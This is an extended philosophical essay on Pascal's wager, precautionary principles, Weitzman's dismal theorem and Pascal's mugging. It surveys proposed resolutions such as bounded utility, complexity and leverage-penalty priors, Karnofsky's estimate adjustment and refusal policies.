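Monton replied in *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager* that someone whose coin lands tails faces the same choice again. If tossing was rational the first time, it is rational again, so the coin will eventually land heads and they will wager for God. But whether they eventually wager depends on the randomizing method. Suppose they roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, and wager for God only if they roll a one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that the chance they ever roll a one is only one half.

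A more natural repair is to break ties by probability. George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected value, people should take the one most likely to win the prize. This seems right, since anyone would prefer a 90% chance of an infinite reward to a 10% chance, but it adds a premise to Pascal's argument. Other repairs change the mathematics instead. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) compares options by their relative utilities. Hájek offers versions in which half of an infinite reward is worth less than the whole. He objects that in such a system an infinite reward plus a little more is also worth more than the reward alone, so salvation would not be the best possible thing, which Pascal believed it was. That is a problem for interpreters of Pascal, but hardly for people who worry about catastrophes, because they don't need extinction to be the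 worst thing conceivable.

The simplest way to repair Pascal's wager is to replace the infinite reward with a very large finite one. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal has only finitely many readers, so one of them has the lowest positive credence in God. If that credence is one in a trillion, a reward worth many trillions of ordinary lives is enough to persuade every reader with a positive credence. Pascal's mugging uses this finite version.

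People who doubt the original premises don't fully avoid the problem with infinity. If they give those premises even a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, they still have to multiply that chance by infinity, and all their options again have the same infinite expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "Pascal's Revenge". It is a good reason to think that using infinite values in this calculation is itself a mistake, apart from anything Pascal did with them.

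### Many gods

The philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could use the same argument just as well. Pascal's table puts every alternative to his God in a single column, including Islam, the gods of Greece and Rome, and religions that nobody has founded. Some of these gods might punish Catholics, and one could even reward people for following the evidence and punish those who believe in the hope of a reward. The many-gods objection is that the wager doesn't settle what to do, because rival hypotheses with equal stakes recommend incompatible actions.

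Critics who raise the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager can mean two things. The stronger claim is that the rival gods cancel exactly, because for every god who rewards an action there is an equally probable one who punishes it to the same degree. The weaker claim is that the answer depends on which god is more probable, so Pascal has to compare probabilities after all.

With infinite rewards and infinite punishments, the expected value of any wager is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Suppose instead that the stakes are finite, and that two gods have probabilities p and q and each gives S to followers and takes S from everyone else. Following the first god has an expected value of (p − q) × S, so the stakes cancel exactly only if p and q are equal. If p is 1 in 1,000, q is 1 in 1,001 and S is a billion, the expected value is still about 1,000. Exact cancellation is therefore a very strong claim,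 and being unable to tell which god is likelier doesn't establish it. But the example also supports the weaker claim, because the decision depends on a difference of about one in a million between the two probabilities, and nobody can judge the probability of a god that finely.

Defenders of Pascal reply that rival gods need not be equally probable. Jeff Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and Schlesinger argue from simplicity, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. They think a perfect being is the simplest kind of god, because perfection implies all the other traditional attributes, whereas a rival god has to be described in further detail. Franklin defends the wager as its original readers would have understood it, and says those Parisians took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka answers that they also knew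 of Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism.

These replies work fairly well against gods that philosophers have made up. James Cargile described one for every real number, each of which likes contemplating its own number more than anything else, and simplicity or tradition is a fair reason to find these gods less probable than Pascal's. But simplicity doesn't separate Catholicism from Islam, which also has a perfect God. And once defenders argue about which religion is more probable, they can no longer use the wager to persuade a reader who thinks that reason can decide nothing here. The many-gods objection doesn't refute every wager of this kind, but it does mean that defenders can no longer avoid estimating probabilities. Because of Thorstad's time of carols hypothesis, people who predict enormous futures have to estimate them too.

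### The catastrophe principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a serious threat without waiting for proof. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread Conference went further, saying that people should take precautions even if science has not fully established how an activity would cause harm, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many other versions.

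As Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a kind of damage, a condition about how much anyone must know of the link between an activity and that damage, and a remedy. What he calls the catastrophe principle combines the worst damage with the weakest knowledge condition. Under this principle, if an activity might lead to a catastrophe, for all anyone knows, people must prevent it.

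Like Pascal's wager, the catastrophe principle requires no estimate of probability. Manson objects, in a version of the many-gods objection, that for all anyone knows the precaution might also lead to a catastrophe. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, repeats Manson's example, in which cuts to greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarist regimes come to power, and they start a nuclear war. Nobody can rule this out, so the principle forbids the cuts. Nobody can rule out a climate catastrophe without the cuts either, so the principle also requires them, which makes it useless as a guide. But this doesn't show that cutting emissions is as dangerous as not cutting them, because the principle doesn't take into account how probable each disaster is.

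Jon Elster's example in *Pascal and decision theory* (2003) is more troublesome than Manson's. He imagines a plausible model of the atmosphere in which global warming wipes out humanity unless people drastically reduce their use of fossil fuels. The case for the reduction seems compelling, because no finite benefit of fossil fuels could outweigh a real possibility of extinction. He then imagines an equally plausible model of the economy in which the reduction leads to economic collapse, nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone. Manson's story only has to be possible, but Elster supposes that both of his models are plausible, so someone who ignores all implausible dangers still has to choose between them.

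Stephen Haller nevertheless thinks that Pascal's reasoning supports precaution. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, he draws on Pascal and the philosopher William James to argue that people who are unmoved by a moral duty to avoid catastrophe, whatever the sacrifice, still have self-interested reasons to take precautions, even if they aren't convinced by the models that predict disaster. He is right that a model doesn't have to be convincing to justify a precaution. Most people who insure their houses don't expect a fire. But insurance adds little danger of its own. When a precaution is itself dangerous, the argument works only if its dangers are smaller than the danger it removes.

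Rendall answers that the stakes are finite. The loss of humanity would be far greater than any disaster in recorded history, but not infinitely so, which means that probabilities still matter and the rival hypotheses don't automatically carry equal weight. Either cutting emissions or increasing them might impoverish the world permanently, but he thinks increasing them is much more likely to do so. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and both theory and evidence suggest that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones, while the hypothesis about depression and war has much less support.

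This seems the right answer to Manson's example, and it leaves Elster's open, as it should. If the evidence for the two models were equally good, we would have no reason to favour either policy on grounds of survival. Elster doesn't claim the evidence is equal, and in practice it seldom is.

Rendall then considers possible disasters for which there is no real evidence. Television broadcasts might attract aliens, who might destroy the Earth or save it. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, so if the stakes are large enough, a vague hunch about which is greater could determine whether we should broadcast anything. Rendall says that we should not dismiss this question, since it was reasonable to ask whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But the physicists who asked that could calculate energy gains and losses. A hunch about aliens has so little support that another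 minute's thought might reverse it, and a policy based on it would be just as unstable.

Rendall also defends the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that prophecies of doom deserve more attention than prophecies of bliss, but he would apply it only to a few well-understood threats, such as nuclear war and climate change. That restriction is necessary because the rule gives no guidance when there is a prophecy of doom on each side.

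### Asking for evidence

Most philosophers who defend a precautionary principle therefore require more than a bare possibility. David Resnik says people should take reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible, and he asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version that applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for the catastrophe.

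Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin alone doesn't defeat Manson's argument, because if extinction is possible whether or not people cut emissions, the two options have the same worst outcome. Gardiner applies the rule only when people have little idea of the probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst results of the other options unacceptable. He also counts only realistic outcomes. If the nuclear war in Manson's story isn't a realistic result of cutting emissions, it is excluded, and cutting emissions then has a much better worst outcome than not cutting them.

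Daniel Steel responds to Manson's objection by requiring the precautionary principle to be consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first chooses the harm to avoid, then looks for the weakest standard of evidence at which the principle never forbids the precautions it recommends. If bare possibility is enough, the principle both requires and forbids emission cuts. The standard therefore has to be just high enough that the evidence for dangerous warming meets it and the evidence for war caused by emission cuts doesn't. Steel's method requires comparing the evidence for the two disasters, but not assigning a probability to either.

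The standard can also be too high. Turner and Hartzell point out that people wanted a precautionary principle precisely for cases where the science is unsettled. If they have to establish that a threat is real before the principle applies, it will not apply in those cases. There is no obvious place to set the standard, and people who disagree about a danger will probably also disagree about whether it meets the standard.

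Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two other ways of making the principle less extreme also have drawbacks. One is to ignore small differences in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that policies A, B and C carry risks of 1%, 1.1% and 1.2%, and that each is somewhat more profitable than the one before. If the rule ignores differences below 0.15 percentage points, it favours B over A and C over B, because the extra profit decides. But it favours A over C, because that difference in risk is too large to ignore, so its rankings form a cycle.

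The other way is to ignore the risk of catastrophe below some threshold. This avoids the circle, but regulators can then no longer judge policies or products one at a time, because a thousand products might each fall just below the threshold while their combined risk is far above it. To apply such a rule consistently, regulators would have to assess together all the policies or products they will ever consider, which Stefánsson says is not feasible. He allows that defenders of the principle could reject the conditions of his proofs. His results apply only when people can at least say which outcomes are more likely, so they don't cover complete ignorance.

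### The dismal theorem

Economists who weigh the costs and benefits of climate policy usually compare probabilities and harms directly, without a special precautionary principle. Martin Weitzman argued, in what became known as the dismal theorem, that this calculation breaks down for some catastrophes because the expected loss has no upper limit.

It starts with uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses a simple formula for the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

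warming = 1.2°C / (1 − g)

Here g measures feedback, the extent to which warming causes further warming. Without feedback, the planet warms by 1.2°C. It warms by about 7°C if g is 0.83 and by 10°C if g is 0.88. As g approaches 1, the warming grows without limit, so a fairly small uncertainty about g leaves some chance of an enormous temperature rise.

In 2009, Weitzman averaged 22 published studies and put the chance of more than 7°C of warming at about 5% and the chance of more than 10°C at about 1%. Warming could also release methane and carbon dioxide from thawing soils, which would add to the warming. Allowing for this, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C in about two centuries. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They only illustrate the theorem, which doesn't depend on them.

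The tail of a probability distribution covers the most extreme outcomes. Weitzman calls a tail fat if the probabilities of these outcomes approach zero more slowly than exponentially. He argues that uncertainty about how the climate works tends to produce fat tails, because people have limited experience, all of it within a narrow range of temperatures, and can't rule out from it that extreme warming is much more likely than it seems.

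A fat tail matters if the harm keeps growing quickly enough. In an invented example, each doubling of the warming makes it eight times less probable, and each extra degree raises the harm by 10%. The harm grows 2.6-fold between 10°C and 20°C, so a degree near 20°C adds about a third as much to the expected loss as a degree near 10°C. But the harm grows 45-fold between 40°C and 80°C, so a degree near 80°C adds more than five times as much as a degree near 40°C. The additions keep growing from there, so the expected loss has no limit. With a thin tail, such as the bell curve's, the probabilities would eventually fall fast enough to shrink the additions towards zero.

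In Weitzman's model, the growing harm comes from the way economists value consumption. An extra unit is worth more to people the less they have, and its value rises without limit as their consumption falls towards zero. If extreme warming could bring consumption arbitrarily close to zero, and the tail is fat, the expected value of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost anything to provide it.

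Weitzman didn't take the infinite expected loss literally. He limited the loss by adding a figure for how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of losing civilisation or the natural world. Economists use a similar figure to value a lower risk of death for one person. With that limit, the expected loss is finite, but its size depends heavily on the figure and on the shape of the tail. He thought these might well matter more than the discount rate, which climate economists had argued about for years.

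Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. These conditions concern the structure of uncertainty and aversion to risk (Nordhaus 2010). For example, if warming has any upper limit, the tail isn't fat in Weitzman's sense and the infinite result disappears. It also disappears if the harm stops growing at some point, as it plausibly does once everyone is dead. A value scale with such a limit is an example of bounded utility.

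According to Rendall, Nordhaus also doubted the danger, arguing that a catastrophe would require three improbable conditions: a very sensitive climate, very high damage, and scientists and governments who remained complacent as the warning signs appeared. Leaving out people's response is a serious flaw in a calculation that looks two centuries ahead, since they could cut emissions faster once they saw the planet warming quickly. How much this helps depends on whether they would still have time.

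Weitzman replied with an example about insurance. One adviser tells a homeowner that she doesn't need full fire insurance because so few houses like hers burn down, and another tells her that she does. If both seem equally credible, she should weigh both views rather than toss a coin to choose between them. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the risk of fire this year is 1 in 10,000, and a 40% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Her overall probability is then 4.6 in 10,000. If she values the cover at $500,000 in the event of a fire, it is worth $230 to her now. She should buy it at $200, even though she thinks the more reassuring adviser is probably right.

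This is a good argument, but it works only if the loss is finite. If the loss from a catastrophe were infinite, every policy that left some chance of a catastrophe would have an infinite expected loss, and all such policies would tie, like the coin toss and the beer in Hájek's objection to Pascal. As Rendall says, the dismal theorem would then offer no practical guidance.

We can compare policies when the loss is finite. Suppose that warming above 20°C would kill eight billion people, that Weitzman's 1% probability is correct, and that cutting emissions would halve that probability. The cuts would then save 40 million lives in expectation. If his figure is a hundred times too high, they would save 400,000. To cancel that smaller benefit, the cuts would have to raise the chance of an equally deadly nuclear war by 1 in 20,000. A critic who relies on the story about depression and war would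 have to argue that the increase is at least that large, not merely that it is possible.

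## Pascal's mugging and the attempts to lower the probability

Weitzman's figures for extreme warming were crude, but they came from climate studies, and he couldn't raise the stakes whenever someone doubted him. In Pascal's mugging, the person asking for money can make the stakes as large as he needs.

### A stranger with a large number

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who asks for five dollars. The stranger says our world is a computer simulation and he has magic powers from outside it. He threatens to use them to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he gets the money. He is almost certainly lying, but if the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth gives an enormous expected death toll.

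In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values a thousand happy days a thousand times as much as one. At those odds, an offer of 10 quadrillion days would only break even, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected return is 100 happy days for a wallet worth one, so Pascal hands it over.

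Bostrom's Pascal has begun to doubt that infinite values make sense, but the mugger says his own powers are "strictly finite". Every number in the mugging is finite, so objections to Pascal's original wager that depend on infinity don't apply. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to pay the mugger has half the expected gain of paying, whereas a coin toss in the original wager still had an infinite expected gain. Still, if Pascal gives the mugger's claim a probability p, any promise of more than 1/p happy days makes the deal favourable, and the mugger asks for p before he names his offer.

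### How the stakes outrun the prior

The threat from Yudkowsky's stranger works against anyone whose priors depend only on how complex a hypothesis is. Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical method of reasoning, measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis. If that program is L bits long, the prior is roughly 2^−L, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of about one in a million.

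A short program can describe an extremely large number. Yudkowsky uses the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which one arrow means exponentiation and each further arrow means repeating the previous operation:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes

Suppose adding an arrow makes the program ten bits longer, which divides the prior by 1,024. Going from 3↑3 to 3↑↑3 multiplies the number of victims by about 282 billion, so the expected number of victims grows by a factor of roughly 276 million. With a third arrow, the number of victims would be too long to write out even with one digit on every atom in the observable universe.

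The stranger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky admits that "magic powers" would take a much longer program to describe than the English words suggest, because the program would have to specify the world outside the simulation and the stranger's link to it. But most of that length is the same whatever number the stranger names. Yudkowsky remarks that multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by even a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible is long would barely reduce it.

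Bostrom's numbers are far too small to cause this problem. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky says he would happily give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability below 1 in 10^18. Even an offer to save 10^100 lives is harmless if the hypothesis takes more than 332 bits to describe, since 2^−332 is about 10^−100. But an offer to save a googolplex of lives, a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, would be harmless only if it took about 10^100 bits to describe, which nobody could plausibly claim. A reply to one mugger may not work against the other, because Bostrom's exploits someone who gives every possible promise the same probability, while Yudkowsky's exploits someone who penalises hypotheses only for complexity.

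Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. He worried about an artificial intelligence that actually calculated this way and had no instinct to dismiss the threat as absurd.

### Sums that don't converge

Sending the stranger away doesn't solve the problem, because someone with these priors should already be considering every hypothesis he might mention. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general result about this. He considered an agent that feeds a number into an unknown environment and gets another number back. The agent's utility, which measures how good an outcome is for it, depends on the number it gets back. He assumed that:

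- the agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far;
- those probabilities never fall below some positive lower bound that a computer could calculate from the environment's program;
- the utility is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded function that a computer could calculate.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't tried does not converge. The sum of probability times utility never settles on a finite number as the agent includes more environments.

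De Blanc lists every program in order and defines B(n) as the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the chosen input. He shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The probabilities have a computable lower bound, so they can shrink only at a computable rate. There are therefore infinitely many environments in which the size of the utility is at least 1 divided by the environment's probability. Each contributes at least 1 or at most −1 to the sum, so the sum can't converge. He concludes that expected utilities converge for a computable utility function if and only if the function is bounded.

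de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If its utility is computable and has no limit in either direction, every policy it could follow has an undefined expected utility. He identifies a questionable assumption, which is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. That is like caring about one's perception of one's family rather than about the family. He suggests dropping this assumption, considering fewer hypotheses, or, most simply, using a bounded utility function.

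The theorem doesn't justify paying the mugger, because if neither paying nor refusing has a defined expected utility, an agent can't rank them. Nor can it rank crossing the road against staying at home. Infinite rewards caused the same problem in Pascal's wager, but here every individual outcome is finite.

### Larger promises, smaller credences

Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal says there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would bring 20,000, because he doubts the man has that much money. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. Pascal goes wrong later, when he agrees to a single probability for any promise, "however extravagantly generous". If his credence kept falling as the promises grew, the mugger couldn't persuade him just by promising more.

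Whether this protects Pascal from the mugger depends on how quickly his credence falls as the promise N rises. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes three cases. If his credence falls more slowly than N rises, for instance as 1/√N, a large enough promise will always persuade him. He would then give a promise of 10^18 days a credence of one in a billion, for an expected gain of a billion days. If his credence falls as 1/N, every promise has the same expected gain. If it falls faster than 1/N, larger promises are worth less in expectation than smaller ones.

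*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* prefers the 1/N rule because, if probability fell faster than that, a mugger could ask for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once. Each small promise would be relatively credible, so someone might accept all of them after rejecting the single large offer. But this only works on people who judge each request separately, since someone who sees that the mugger is making one large promise in instalments can refuse them all.

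A harder question is why credence should fall even as fast as 1/N. We have good reason to doubt large promises from ordinary debtors because they run out of money, but a magician may have no such limit. Someone who could create 10 quadrillion happy days could quite plausibly create a hundred times as many. Complexity priors also fall far too slowly, as the arrow notation shows.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue to show that an inventive mugger can beat a rule Pascal has already chosen. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so no promise has an expected gain of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then claims that 2^x colleagues are silently making the same promise, and that each is as likely as he is to keep it. Although Pascal gives this story a probability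 of only 1 in 10^18, the colleagues add about 115,000 days to the expected gain if x is 100. Pascal can defeat this move by replacing x with 2^x in his formula, but the mugger can then make a bigger claim.

Hiller and Hasan also argue that the mugger's behaviour is evidence against his claim. Someone with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so by Bayes' rule his attempt to get it makes it less likely that he has them. They are surely right, but unless this evidence gets stronger as the promise grows, it lowers Pascal's credence only by a fixed factor. The mugger can cancel this reduction by multiplying his offer by the same factor.

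### The leverage penalty

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason why credence should shrink in proportion as the stakes grow. If N people exist, only a few can be in a position to decide the fate of all N, so a randomly chosen person has about a 1/N chance of being one of those few. Yudkowsky calls this the leverage penalty. The penalty cancels the stakes, because N lives multiplied by a probability of 1/N is always one life.

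This rule is based on how many people could possibly be so important, not just on a wish to avoid paying the mugger. But in *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky objects that someone who applied it could never believe some things, however good the evidence was. In his example, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, and the listener puts the chance that he can do so at one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky to reveal a fiery portal that everyone in the street can see, and the listener still doesn't believe him. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, the evidence would have to be about a googolplex times more likely if the mugger were honest than if he were not. No human experience can be evidence that strong, because it is always more likely that the listener's neurons misfired and produced the experience.

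In his next example, which has no mugger, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. They imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. Since those people will exist only if humanity doesn't destroy itself first, the equations also imply that people alive now can affect a googolplex of lives. The listener must therefore reject the equations, however well they fit. This case seems to me the most damaging, because the number of people who would benefit from a physical theory is irrelevant to whether it is true.

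Yudkowsky found that the penalty does less harm if the listener updates on the evidence and acts on the result. If the portal is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the probability that the mugger is honest from 1/N to a billion over N. With N lives at stake, five dollars then saves an expected billion lives, so the listener pays. N cancels out, so their willingness to pay depends only on how good the evidence is. Yudkowsky is uneasy that the listener behaves sensibly while being almost perfectly certain that the money will do nothing.

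Updating also answers an objection in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. If N counts everyone who will ever live, the 1/N rule seems to give today's humans only a one-in-billions chance of being able to do anything about global warming. But people can easily find out that they live in the twenty-first century. Yudkowsky works through a bigger case, in which the 100 billion humans born so far determine what happens to 10^80 centuries of future life. The prior for being one of them is about 10^−68, so overcoming it takes 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second. The penalty causes trouble only with numbers like a googolplex, which are far larger than anything in the visible universe.

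The leverage penalty still isn't enough by itself. Saving one expected life for five dollars would be a very good bargain, so the listener should pay even before the sky opens. And if the probability of being able to save N lives is about 1/N for every N, each N adds about one expected life to the total, so the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky concludes that the prior needs both a leverage penalty and a complexity penalty.

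Yudkowsky admits to his imagined mugger that he would take the claim seriously if he saw the portal. The mugger replies that the evidence a human could receive has finite strength, so a coherent person who could be convinced by it must already give the claim more than a 1 in 3↑↑↑3 chance. Multiplied by the stakes, that chance makes paying worthwhile now. Yudkowsky accepts that his position is incoherent. He says that if he saw the portal, he would conclude that his prior had been a mistake, but he won't revise it just because someone asks him to imagine seeing one. People do seem to think this way, and perhaps they have to, because nobody can work out everything their beliefs imply. But accepting incoherence means giving up the claim that a single well-chosen prior solves the problem, which Yudkowsky himself called "wide-open".

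### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky proposed a reply based on how people should treat rough estimates. His 2011 GiveWell post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, criticised donors who choose charities by explicit expected-value formulas even when the evidence is weak. The LessWrong version also offers his approach to rough estimates as a "solution" to Pascal's mugging.

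Karnofsky treats an estimate as a noisy measurement to combine with a prior. Suppose the value of a donor's options follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then estimates the value of one option at E, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the expected value after seeing the estimate is

E / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 10/101, or about 0.1. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001. When the error grows in proportion to the estimate, a bolder claim ends up worth less than a modest one, so the mugger's offer becomes less attractive as he raises it.

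This result depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. The prior puts the chance of a true value above 1,000 at roughly 10^−217,000, so the calculation treats almost any explanation of a high estimate as more likely than a high value. Suppose instead that this prior is right for 999 options in 1,000, but that one in 1,000 comes from a much wider normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The adjusted values are then very different:

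| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, mixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 |

With the mixed prior, the larger of the two rough estimates is worth more than four times as much as the smaller one. The last row shows that the normal prior also has the fault Yudkowsky found in the leverage penalty. If a careful study puts a value at 1,000, give or take 10, the normal prior reduces it to 9.9, a result so absurd that almost anyone would decide the prior was wrong.

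Whether the tails are thin is partly an empirical question. For charities of a familiar kind, past projects provide some evidence about how often results are exceptional, and the adjustment protects well against optimistic estimates. No such record exists for people who claim magic powers. A complexity prior has fat tails, because laws of nature that allow enormous payoffs needn't take much longer to describe than laws that don't. Someone who uses a normal prior against the mugger has therefore assumed that the tails are thin, which is what they needed to show.

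### Opposite possibilities

Another reply is that the mugger might do the opposite of what he says. He could kill his victims because someone paid him, or spare them because someone refused. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post compared the threat to the possibility that typing "QWERTYUIOP" causes a catastrophe outside the simulation. Typing those letters might just as easily prevent one, so nobody needs to avoid them.

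Another commenter answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the mugger's words make it slightly more likely that paying saves lives than that it causes deaths. Yudkowsky says the infinities in the original wager were similar enough for people to claim that rival gods cancel out, but that finite probabilities won't balance exactly unless some principle requires it. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, a difference between the probabilities in the trillionth decimal place would outweigh everything else in the decision.

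Hiller and Hasan defend cancellation anyway, with a "many muggers" reply modelled on the many-gods objection. In their dialogue, a stranger tells Pascal that another figure in the alley might reward him with 1,000 quadrillion days for keeping his wallet. Nobody had mentioned this outcome, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the one the mugger described. They argue that Pascal may disregard a remote possibility when he notices an equally likely and valuable one that favours the opposite choice, but that he shouldn't disregard small probabilities in general. For example, the chance that the mugger will knock him out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny, but stepping back reduces it, and no matching danger offsets that reduction.

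This is a sensible account of why the offer seems so worthless and why small ordinary risks still matter, but it doesn't establish that the two sides are equal. Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set of remote possibilities than from the other. That claim relies on the principle of indifference, and these possibilities are no easier to divide into equal parts than the ways humanity could end. As with rival gods, the choice depends on a difference in probability far too small for anyone to judge.

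### Planning for mistakes

Pascal could also admit that he is bad at estimating tiny probabilities. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him soon after the mugging that a gang of muggers preys on people who maximise expected utility, and asks him to decide in advance how to respond.

In the first model, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and the other half a 10^−20 chance. Pascal's guesses about which kind he faces are no better than chance, so whatever he guesses, the true probability averages about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and then offers enough happy days to make the deal look 50% better than fair. If Pascal guesses 10^−16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days, which are really worth about 0.75 of a day in expectation, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger offers 1.5 ×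 10^20 days, which are worth more than 7,500, so he should plan to accept, even though this mugger looks less honest to him.

In the second, more realistic model, Pascal is equally likely to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. As in Szabo's symmetric case, these errors don't cancel, because an overestimate adds more to an average than an underestimate takes away. Russell supposes that the true probabilities centre on 10^−16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and that Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three. Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225, which protects him from a mugger who promises a hundredfold expected return but not a thousandfold one. He should multiply an estimate of 10^−20 by about 1,500, so a suspicious-looking mugger can again do better than an honest-looking one.

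The correction is always finite, so a large enough offer still outweighs it. Russell separates this problem of principle from the practical problem of estimating long shots well. He thinks planning does help with the practical problem, for example when donors compare mosquito nets with speculative projects. Donors whose errors resemble Pascal's should usually scale down their estimates for the speculative projects, unless an estimate is already surprisingly low.

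### Refusing as a policy

A person could instead decide never to pay, even when the calculation favors paying. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that anyone who takes such threats seriously can be controlled by whoever invents a large enough number, and that word of this will get around. This argument works better against threats than against promises. If everyone knows that threats don't work, even a stranger with real powers has less reason to make them, so a policy of refusal may save lives. When the mugger promises happy days, refusing deters nobody from doing harm. It saves Pascal a few wallets, but he gives up a chance of the reward that he thought was worth more than a wallet.

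Pascal might also refuse to state a probability, so that Bostrom's mugger couldn't use it to set the offer. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that no probability for "any promise" can exist, because an infinite series of positive numbers would have to add up to either 1 or infinity. This is wrong, since 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on adds up to 1/2. Hiller and Hasan have a better objection to refusing: Pascal would need some independent reason to withhold a probability here and not everywhere else. Refusing also doesn't help against Yudkowsky's stranger, who can start with an enormous number.

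### Choosing a prior for its consequences

When Hiller and Hasan's Pascal changes his formula to defeat the colleagues, he admits that his only reason for the new one is that it lets him keep his wallet. In 2007, Yudkowsky considered a similar fix, giving a lower prior to hypotheses that would take a lot of computing to simulate. He asked, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" He pointed out that by the same rule we should suspect that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop would take less computing.

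There are reasons to choose a prior by its results. Evidence alone can't determine which prior to start with. We also can't prove that simple hypotheses deserve a higher prior, but without some such preference we couldn't learn anything from experience. If a prior makes every expected utility undefined, as in de Blanc's theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility can't use it to make decisions and may need a different prior.

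A prior is a belief about the world, so it also affects judgments outside the mugging. Hanson's penalty at least has an argument behind it that doesn't depend on the mugging. But it still leads to the rejection of good equations about dark energy, and saving five dollars doesn't justify that. A prior chosen only to avoid paying the mugger has even less support, and anyone could choose one in the same way to avoid an expensive precaution.

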